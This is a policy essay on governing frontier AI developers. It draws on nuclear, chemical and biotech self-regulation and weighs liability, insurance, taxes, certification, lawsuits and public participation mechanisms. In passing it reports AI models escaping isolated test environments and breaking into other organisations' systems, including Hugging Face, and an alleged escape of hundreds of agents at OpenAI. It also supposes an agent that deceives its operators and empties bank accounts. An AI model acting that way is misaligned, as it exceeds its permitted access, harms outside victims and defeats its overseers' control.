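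Nobody can say whether either set of rules would have stopped a dangerous organism, because none of the feared epidemics happened. If the hazard was always tiny, much laxer rules would have produced the same result. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines in 1976, argues that neither the later absence of harm nor the later benefits should count when people judge Asilomar. The same applies to the Cambridge board. We can judge how both groups reached their decisions, but neither has shown that it could contain a serious risk.

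Including lay members did not bring every risk into the debate either. The Harvard geneticist George Church told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had focused on accidents and completely ignored the possibility that someone would use the technique as a weapon. Deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

INPO and Responsible Care each followed a disaster, tried to rescue a shared reputation, and excluded the public. Because they were alike in these ways, their differences are a reasonable guide to what makes self-governance protect outsiders, although two programmes and one episode in biology are a small sample. King and Lenox, who also caution that they studied a single case, suggest that an industry needs penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people outside the industry who can see what a company is really doing.

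| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes, through reputation and insurance | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through the threat of legislation | Probably, through reputation and new laws |
| Someone else inspects each member | Yes | No | Partly, through local committees | At some companies |
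| Unsafe conduct has a serious cost | Yes, including closure | Rarely | Partly, through federal funding and city law | Fines that are small for these companies |
| Members compete fiercely | No | Yes | Yes, for discoveries | Yes |

Frontier AI has one clear advantage in its small number of companies. Only about a dozen had published safety frameworks when Stelling and colleagues assessed them, compared with roughly 180 members of the chemical association. Companies in a small group can more easily notice who is cutting corners, and each has more to lose if self-governance collapses. A serious AI disaster would also probably damage every developer's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators.

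Shared reputation is a weak safeguard by itself, though. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to let the others do the work. AI developers may also hope to gain from a rival's accident if customers see them as the safer choice. And an industry can defend its reputation with publicity, as the chemical industry did to some extent with Responsible Care.

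Inspection is improving, for example through Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but it depends heavily on the companies' consent. Unlike INPO, which inspects its members' nuclear plants, the Frontier Model Forum does not include inspecting members' laboratories in its stated work. AI companies also have much more to hide from one another than electricity companies did, so inspection by rivals' staff would be harder to arrange.

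Outsiders also lack good measurements. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's shortcomings only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable public record of how much catastrophic risk each AI developer creates. Researchers can score a company's written framework, but that is closer to counting Responsible Care's management practices than to measuring emissions.

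Penalties are the weakest point. The NRC could close a reactor, while California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. It would take 2,800 maximum fines to offset the $2.8 billion saving in the invented example. Fines also bring bad publicity and legal trouble, which may matter more to a company than the money. But a company can avoid fines by promising less in its framework.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, draw a similar conclusion from other industries. Private bodies have been good at technical coordination, as when American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges. Where the public's interests were at stake, private rules lasted when a government backed them. The private body that oversees American stockbrokers, for example, works under a federal agency. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes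 clear who is liable, so AI developers face little of the pressure that insurers put on nuclear operators. They also worry that voluntary rules can reduce support for binding ones by giving the appearance of accountability.

They propose that governments define the results they want and license independent organisations to test whether developers achieve them. Freedman runs Fathom, which published the article, so they are not neutral about this design. Their broader point about government backing fits the nuclear and chemical cases well.

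As of late 2026, the fourth premise is mostly true of frontier AI. Conscience, reputation and some new laws lead developers to take some account of outsiders' losses, but probably much less than the full amount. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about the present arrangement, but exclusion alone is not enough to make self-governance fail. If a regulator could inspect developers and halt dangerous work, the rules might become much safer even if the public still had no direct part in writing them.

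Someone who thinks exclusion alone makes self-governance fail could fairly reply that a regulator of this kind is itself a way of including the public. The industries discussed here can't be used to refute this, because in each of them a public body eventually set or enforced some of the rules. These cases show that outsiders can be fairly safe without being represented in the industry's own institution, but not that they would be safe if nobody acted for them.

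### Problems that would remain if everyone had a vote

Some weaknesses of developers' rules have little to do with who writes them. One way to identify these is to ask what would still be wrong with a company's safety framework if everyone on Earth had voted on it.

Even if everyone excluded from developers' rule-making could vote on the rules, the voters would have no experience of human extinction, the worst outcome, and could not learn from it afterwards. The fishers at Alanya could refine their rotation of fishing spots by trial and error because a bad season cost them only some income. The nuclear and chemical industries also learned from events they had lived through, and reorganised themselves only after Three Mile Island and Bhopal.

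Voters also would not know how large the risk is. Experts disagree widely about it, and people cannot learn how a new model will behave by voting. Like OpenAI, voters would probably have underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, though they might have insisted on monitoring every model anyway. Rivals elsewhere could also ignore the vote.

Critics therefore need to be careful about which failures they blame on exclusion. The frameworks' low scores, for example, may partly reflect how new the field is. Exclusion is a better explanation when a company understands a danger, could reduce it at a reasonable cost and chooses not to because other people would suffer most of the harm.

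The biologists at Asilomar had a partial answer to how to study a danger that might be irreversible. They could experiment on weakened organisms in sealed laboratories, which limited the harm a mistake could do, and they did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. AI developers try to do something similar by testing models in isolated computer systems, but that isolation failed when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

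## Making developers pay for harm to outsiders

If a developer had to pay for every break-in by one of its models, it would have a strong reason to isolate its models better, even though the victims had no part in writing its rules. Economists call it internalisation when a developer is made to bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. Lawsuits, insurance or taxes can do this, though they don't give outsiders a say in the rules.

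### Liability and its limits

Victims who sue for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the developer's activity harmed them. American courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, because even careful blasting can wreck a neighbour's house.

Suppose an AI agent causes $10 billion of damage, with hospitals losing $9.5 billion and the agent's developer losing $500 million. Without liability, the developer's share of the loss, φ, is 5%. If the developer must compensate the hospitals in full, φ rises to 100%, and it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The court doesn't need to know which precautions those are, which is an advantage when developers understand their models far better than judges do.

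But φ falls again once the damage exceeds what the company owns, no matter how much the court awards. Extinction would leave no victims to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A small accident can show that a developer took a much larger risk. If an agent deceives its operators and empties a few bank accounts, for example, the same fault might have led it to do something far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses. The court would base them on the expected loss from the uninsurable part of the risk, meaning harm too large for anyone to pay for. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement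 because the aim is to correct the developer's incentives.

Suppose an accident causes $100 million of harm and shows that the developer's way of running agents also carried a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the developer could pay at most $1 trillion, the other $9 trillion would go unpaid. A 0.01% chance of a $9 trillion loss is an expected loss of $900 million, so the court should add $900 million to the $100 million in compensation. The table shows the savings from safeguards that would have prevented both the accident and the risk of catastrophe.

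| | Saving to the developer, compensation only | Saving to the developer, with the punitive award | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Catastrophe, the part the developer could pay | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Catastrophe, the unpaid part | Nothing | $900 million | $900 million |
| Total | $200 million | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

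With compensation alone, the developer would refuse to spend $500 million on these safeguards. With the punitive award, it would gladly spend that much.

This assumes that the accident was certain to happen without the safeguards and certain to end in a judgment. If only half of such accidents led to a judgment, the punitive award would have to be $1.9 billion. The developer must also expect the award when it chooses its safeguards, and be able to pay it. A developer could probably pay an award of this size. Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Estimating the risk is much harder. A court that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would award $9 billion, and without a record of past catastrophes, it could not tell which figure was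 right.

The most doubtful assumption is that the same safeguards prevent both accidents and catastrophes. A developer might stop its agents from reaching bank websites without reducing their tendency to deceive. It would then have fewer accidents and pay fewer awards, while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Large awards also give companies a reason to hide accidents. And some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, might happen without a smaller accident first.

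American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The award in the example is nine times the compensation, just inside the usual limit. But if the accident had cost only $1 million and revealed the same danger, the right award would be 900 times the compensation. Courts would therefore find it hardest to charge the full amount when an accident does little damage but reveals a large danger.

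### When insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay before anything goes wrong. Suppose a law required every frontier developer to hold $100 billion of cover for harm to outsiders. If insurers thought a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, they would charge it at least $100 million a year.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for some of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. A flat premium of $100 million a year doesn't reduce the risk, because the developer pays the same whether or not it monitors its models. If the insurer halves the premium for developers that monitor their models well, monitoring saves them $50 million a year. Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse to cover dangerous practices, require customers to pay the first part of any loss, and fund safety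 research.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can add little when a company already has good reasons to be careful, such as the risk of hurting its own customers and losing their business. They can add most when catastrophic accidents would hurt people who are not customers, because market pressure is weak and managers are prone to overconfidence. Frontier AI fits this case well. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share, and that each invests too little in safety research because others share the benefits.

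Whether insurers reduce the risk depends on how they compete. Critics whom Trout discusses found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A developer could also look for the least demanding insurer. Trout therefore recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leads the few major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to check on the other developers. The mandate would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the company would keep the whole risk.

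This design is sensible and resembles the arrangements that helped discipline nuclear operators. But developers would own the mutual, so outsiders would still depend on an institution run by the companies that endanger them. If every member preferred low premiums and light inspection, the mutual might provide both. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

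Insurers also have limited money. According to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its current cover might not be sufficient. In an amended version, Anthropic conceded that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An insurer with $100 billion at stake would lose no more in a $10 trillion catastrophe than in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that only make the larger disaster less likely.

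### Pooled cover for nuclear reactors

The United States has required nuclear power operators to carry accident cover since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the present rules, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $165 million for each of its reactors. Together these two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. No accident has yet cost enough to trigger the shared layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million.

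The shared layer gives each operator a financial incentive to care how carefully the others run their plants. The cap on liability weakens that incentive, because it leaves the public with the cost of the worst accidents. Congress accepted the cap because private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. AI developers are already spending enormous sums without such a cap, so they do not seem to need one.

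Copying the cap would greatly weaken developers' incentives. In the $10 trillion example, a developer that could lose $1 trillion bears 10% of the loss. If the law capped its liability at $16 billion and it lost nothing else, it would bear 0.16%. But a pool doesn't need a cap. Five developers could each promise $100 billion towards one another's disasters and remain liable for their own disasters up to the value of everything else they have. With so few members, though, a single disaster that brought down the whole industry could also empty the pool.

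### Taxing the risk itself

A government could instead tax each developer on the losses it expects the developer to impose on others. In the earlier invented example, a developer that would bear 10% of a $10 trillion loss chose to run a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. The expected loss to other people was $18 billion, so the developer would owe that much in tax. Spending another $4.6 billion on safety would cut the risk to 0.02% and the tax to $1.8 billion, which makes full care the cheapest choice. Unlike damages from a lawsuit, the tax is collected before a catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on a court surviving or a company being able to pay $10 trillion.

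Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give practical reasons to favor AI taxes in general. Companies already know how to pay taxes, governments know how to collect them, and the revenue could fund the inspectors that other kinds of regulation need. Congress can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, avoiding the Senate filibuster. But Faivre and Cen see taxes as an addition to other rules, and warn that companies may move their activity to places with lower taxes.

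Catastrophic risk is difficult to tax because it can't be measured directly. A utility company can meter a data centre's electricity use, but there is no equivalent way to measure the chance that a model will cause a disaster. If one official estimated the developer's risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, its tax would be $900 million under the first estimate and $90 billion under the second.

The government could tax something easier to measure, such as computing power, but this would also discourage useful computing and make safeguards that need extra computing, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, more expensive. Basing the tax on safety tests would reward developers for doing well in the tests, which is not always the same as being safe. A rough tax could still slow the race and raise money for oversight, but it would do much less to reward a developer that finds a way to make its models safer.

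### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability in return for outside checks. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models.

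Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas several private bodies could try different methods. They could examine a whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. They could also help rivals share safety research, which competition law makes risky to do directly. That risk is realistic, since a lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

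In return, people harmed by a criminal who used a certified model could not make the developer pay. This removes liability where it works best, in cases where the developer could pay for all the damage. A large developer that could be made to pay for $1 billion of damage would have good reason to prevent it. The protection matters less for the worst catastrophes, since most victims would go unpaid anyway, but courts would lose the smaller misuse cases in which they could have awarded Weil's punitive damages. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose model broke into a hospital on its own could presumably still face a claim.

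The risk of losing its certificate would restore some pressure on a developer. The amount of pressure depends on the lawsuits it would face without one, so the bargain works only if liability is already strong enough to worry developers. Certifying bodies that compete for business may also become lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but a developer that can choose its inspector and pays for the inspection still has considerable influence.

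### The lawsuits of 2026

Congress had not regulated AI safety by November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Victims in the United States therefore rely mainly on state laws about negligence, dangerous products, nuisance and consumer protection, and courts are still working out how these apply to AI. California can fine developers under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, but the fines do not compensate anyone.

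Several states have sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Florida's attorney general said the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

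On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are seeking two court orders rather than money. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The second would stop AI systems from directing research into more capable successors.

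The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices. They argue that frontier development creates a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as health and safety. They cite as evidence the executives' own warnings and a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. They allege that in one of these incidents, hundreds of agents escaped at OpenAI and the company did not notice for days. The law allows private plaintiffs to sue only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work.

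The plaintiffs also argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That is close to the lesson of the nuclear industry, where self-governance worked with the backing of a regulator that could close plants. But the plaintiffs are asking a judge, not a regulator, to stop a danger that lies mostly in the future, and the judge's order would not bind developers in China. To find the nuisance unreasonable, the judge would also have to weigh the danger against the benefits of AI on behalf of everyone who might be affected. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

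### What payment leaves undecided

Before a developer can pay for a loss, somebody has to decide whose losses count and what they are worth. Suppose a government taxed a developer for creating a 0.01% chance of human extinction and valued each life at the usual $10 million. The tax would be $340 billion if it counted only people in the United States, and $8 trillion if it counted everyone alive. No developer could pay $8 trillion, so a tax that high would amount to a ban. Counting future generations would raise it further.

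The Bhopal leak shows how much this choice can matter. In 1986 an American judge sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide to Indian courts, where the company settled for $470 million. At $10 million a life, 3,000 deaths would come to $30 billion. An AI developer that expected to pay foreign victims so little would have much less reason to protect them.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, regardless of what developers pay. A tax or an insurance premium lets a developer go ahead as long as it pays, but half of the Australians in Noetel's survey rejected even a 1% risk of catastrophe. Some of them would probably want a limit that no company could exceed by paying more.

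American liability law gives the public a small part in these decisions. In many cases a jury decides whether a company took reasonable care and how much it should pay, although a judge alone would decide the non-profits' suit. Juries hear only cases that reach trial, after somebody has been hurt, and nobody outside the country can serve on them.

Payment can largely replace participation for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, where people agree that the victim suffered a loss and the developer can afford to compensate for it. It is a poor substitute when people disagree about how much risk to run, because whoever sets the price or the limit makes that choice for everyone else. Developers are trying to influence that choice too. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage,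 or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A leak of the draft allowed safety advocates to object that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

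## Ways to give the public a say

An inclusion mechanism gives outside risk-bearers, or someone acting for them, a part in making the rules. The least it can offer is information, because people can't criticise a rule they have never seen. Safety advocates, for example, could object to Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked it. More generous mechanisms ask people what they think, give them a vote, or let them block a decision. Because a developer could ignore a vote or a veto, the strongest mechanisms give somebody standing to enforce, which is the right to have a court or regulator compel the developer to obey.

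Sherry Arnstein, who worked on city planning in the United States, drew a similar ladder in 1969, with eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle and counted it as tokenism, because officials could listen to residents and then do as they liked. Researchers who reviewed 80 attempts to involve the public in AI found that the vast majority went no further than consulting particular communities on narrow details, according to *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

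| Degree of say | Example | Who takes part | Decision | Can the developer ignore them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Frameworks that California makes developers publish | Anyone who reads them | None directly | Yes |
| Consultation | Anthropic's 2023 public-input experiment | About 1,000 Americans | How a chatbot behaves | Yes |
| Consultation | The EU's Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 organisations and experts | How developers manage severe risks | Partly, since signing is voluntary |
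| Vote | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Up to five trustees | Who sits on the board | No |
| Veto | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of its non-profit parent | Whether to release a model | No |
| Veto | US government access before release | Federal officials | Whether to release a model | Not in practice |
| Standing to enforce | California's agreement with OpenAI | The state's attorney general | Whether OpenAI keeps its promises | No |

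### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself.

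*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on a public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is some evidence against the fear that involving lay people would make a technical product worse.

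*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the result but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants like govern everyone. The researchers had softened this by leaving out statements that divided the main groups of opinion. That works for a principle such as treating users fairly, but it would probably never produce a risk tolerance for catastrophes, because people disagree about how much risk to accept, as the Australians in Noetel's survey did.

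The organisers also kept most of the power. According to Huang and colleagues, four of the researchers turned the public's statements into principles. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle, so participants could not be sure that a principle they supported affected the model, even if it was adopted. Anthropic did not switch its products to the public constitution, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

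OpenAI has run similar projects. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. OpenAI continues to invest in such projects, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But OpenAI wrote the survey questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

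Both companies asked people how a model should treat its users, but not how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. They could easily have used the same method to ask this. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the whole population's answer, so neither cost nor sample size is the obstacle. A company might reasonably worry that people would answer without much thought. It might also not want to publish a number it was failing to meet.

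### What France did with a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly deals with the first worry by giving people time to learn. Organisers choose members by lot, much like a jury, and the members hear from experts and debate before recommending anything. One of the most closely studied is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which President Emmanuel Macron set up in 2019 after protests against a fuel tax.

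The convention had 150 members who roughly mirrored the French population in age, sex, education and region. They met for seven long weekends over nine months to work out how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. They produced 149 proposals, many detailed enough for lawyers to turn into legislation.

Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. He rejected three of them almost at once, including a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals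 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The members did their job, but they depended entirely on a promise that nobody could enforce. Ireland handled this better. In 2017, its assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion. The government put the central question to a referendum the next year, and 66% voted for the change. Politicians could have ignored the assembly only until the referendum.

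An assembly would suit the question of how much risk people should run for a given benefit. It would be much less useful for judging whether a particular model exceeds that level, which takes specialists and often has to happen within weeks. A risk tolerance shouldn't need to change with every model, so an assembly could set one and revisit it every few years, even though nine months is slow compared with Anthropic, which revised its safety policy five times in 2026. *To be truly participative* makes a similar distinction between decisions that are urgent and those that only seem urgent to the engineers. The article also warns that travel, translation and payment for participants can cost more than the AI in a small project in Malawi, but a frontier developer could easily afford an assembly.

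### Who wrote Europe's Code of Practice

Public authorities can also consult people while they write binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do this. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants commented, including developers, other companies, academics, campaign groups and observers from national governments. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025.

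Companies that build models had their own workshops with the chairs, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave industry a privileged position. One change between drafts fits the complaint. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, while the third moved it to a list of risks they need only consider. The final Code concentrates on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The narrowing is only weak evidence of industry capture, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, which gave the chairs a legal reason to shorten the list.

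By contrast, a smaller consultation widened the scope of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The paper first covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with people from universities, companies, governments and civil society, it also covered harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. Wider participation may therefore draw attention away from catastrophe and towards harms that people already experience. Those harms are real, but people who support inclusion mainly to prevent extinction should expect it to bring other concerns onto the agenda.

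The thousand participants in the drafting changed the rules on acceptable risk less than their number suggests. Under the second draft, each company would have been asked to say when it would stop because its safeguards were insufficient for "keeping risk below an unacceptable level". Under the final version, companies must set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin for uncertainty (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The participants helped design this procedure, but each company still proposes its own criteria.

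Companies can also decline to sign the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, so the main effect of refusing is that they have to show compliance in some other way.

### A number from the nuclear regulator

Other dangerous industries don't let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and that for American airliners the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per nuclear plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

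The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers the best model of how to choose such a number openly. After the Three Mile Island accident, it held workshops in 1981, published draft safety goals for public comment in 1982, tried them out for two years, and adopted them in 1986. One goal is that, for people living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal uses the same percentage for cancer deaths.

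An American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows about one death per two million people a year. If a public body set the same limit on everyone's risk from AI, the yearly chance of extinction could not exceed one in two million. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year, or 20,000 times the limit. The public might choose a looser limit for AI, because it could cure diseases as well as generate profits, but people could at least see the figure and argue about it.

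Commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate made the final decision. The public could comment but had no vote. The commission uses the goals to judge whether its own rules are strict enough, not as a condition of any plant's licence. This is sensible when the estimates are uncertain.

The difficulty of estimating catastrophic risks is the best argument for leaving AI thresholds to experts. Nuclear engineers can trace how a stuck valve might lead to a meltdown and put rough odds on each step, but AI researchers can't yet do this for most catastrophes. Raman and colleagues caution that estimates for rare events may span a very broad range, so a public limit of one in two million might not settle whether a system is acceptable. Developers therefore use capability thresholds, which experts have to write.

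But this argument concerns how to measure risk, and someone still has to choose how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with working out how large the risks are, and elected representatives and regulators, informed by public attitudes, decide what is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of taking over that decision.

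They make the history sound more democratic than it was. Appointed officials and specialists did most of the work on nuclear safety. They also dismiss existential risk as speculative, which many AI experts would dispute. But Starr's distinction doesn't depend on either point. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has even more reason to object to a company deciding how much risk to accept.

A fixed public limit on risk would catch gradual increases that companies' own judgments can miss. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's previous one. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and every company considers 10% acceptable, then after 20 models the risk is nearly seven times what it was at the start, although nobody approved a large increase.

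Governments have shown some interest in setting thresholds. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define them before their next summit, in Paris. They met in Paris in February 2025 but did not agree on any.

### Votes on company boards

Even a good public limit works only if people inside the company insist on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given bodies outside their management some control over their boards of directors.

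Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders have enough votes to decide the other three, so ordinary shareholders can't force the company to put profit first.

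In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. But one of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in October. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei could break a tie in most cases, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

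Employees can also check the trust. The board's nominating committee can object and let the staff vote if the trust nominates one particular director of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust has more reason to be comfortable with the board's safety and risk committee, because both members of that committee came from the trust.

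The trustees answer mainly to one another. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and as of early October Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs them, loops wrote. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The current ones include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The public could do nothing if the trustees neglected it, although trustees with no shares and no voters to please may well be wiser than an elected body.

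The limits of the trustees' power are also unclear. Frazier had not seen anything in the company's prospectus that clearly gives the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The trustees could replace directors who allowed a bad release, but they might act too late.

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors, which gives it more control than Anthropic's trust has. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which should help keep him independent of the commercial company.

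In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement over safety. The episode still shows that a board with the legal right to act can lose if employees and investors oppose it. Anthropic's employee vote could cause the same problem, since many of the voters own shares that might lose value in a safety dispute.

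The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes involving people other than appointed insiders. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could advise the company or hold a seat on its board. Juries could judge when a model's effects on society had crossed a threshold. *Shared Code* also favours giving workers more power, as the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks did by granting employees stock with ten times the usual votes, but warns that well-paid staff won't necessarily act in the public interest. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic on the 2023 experiment, so it has a stake in such ideas.

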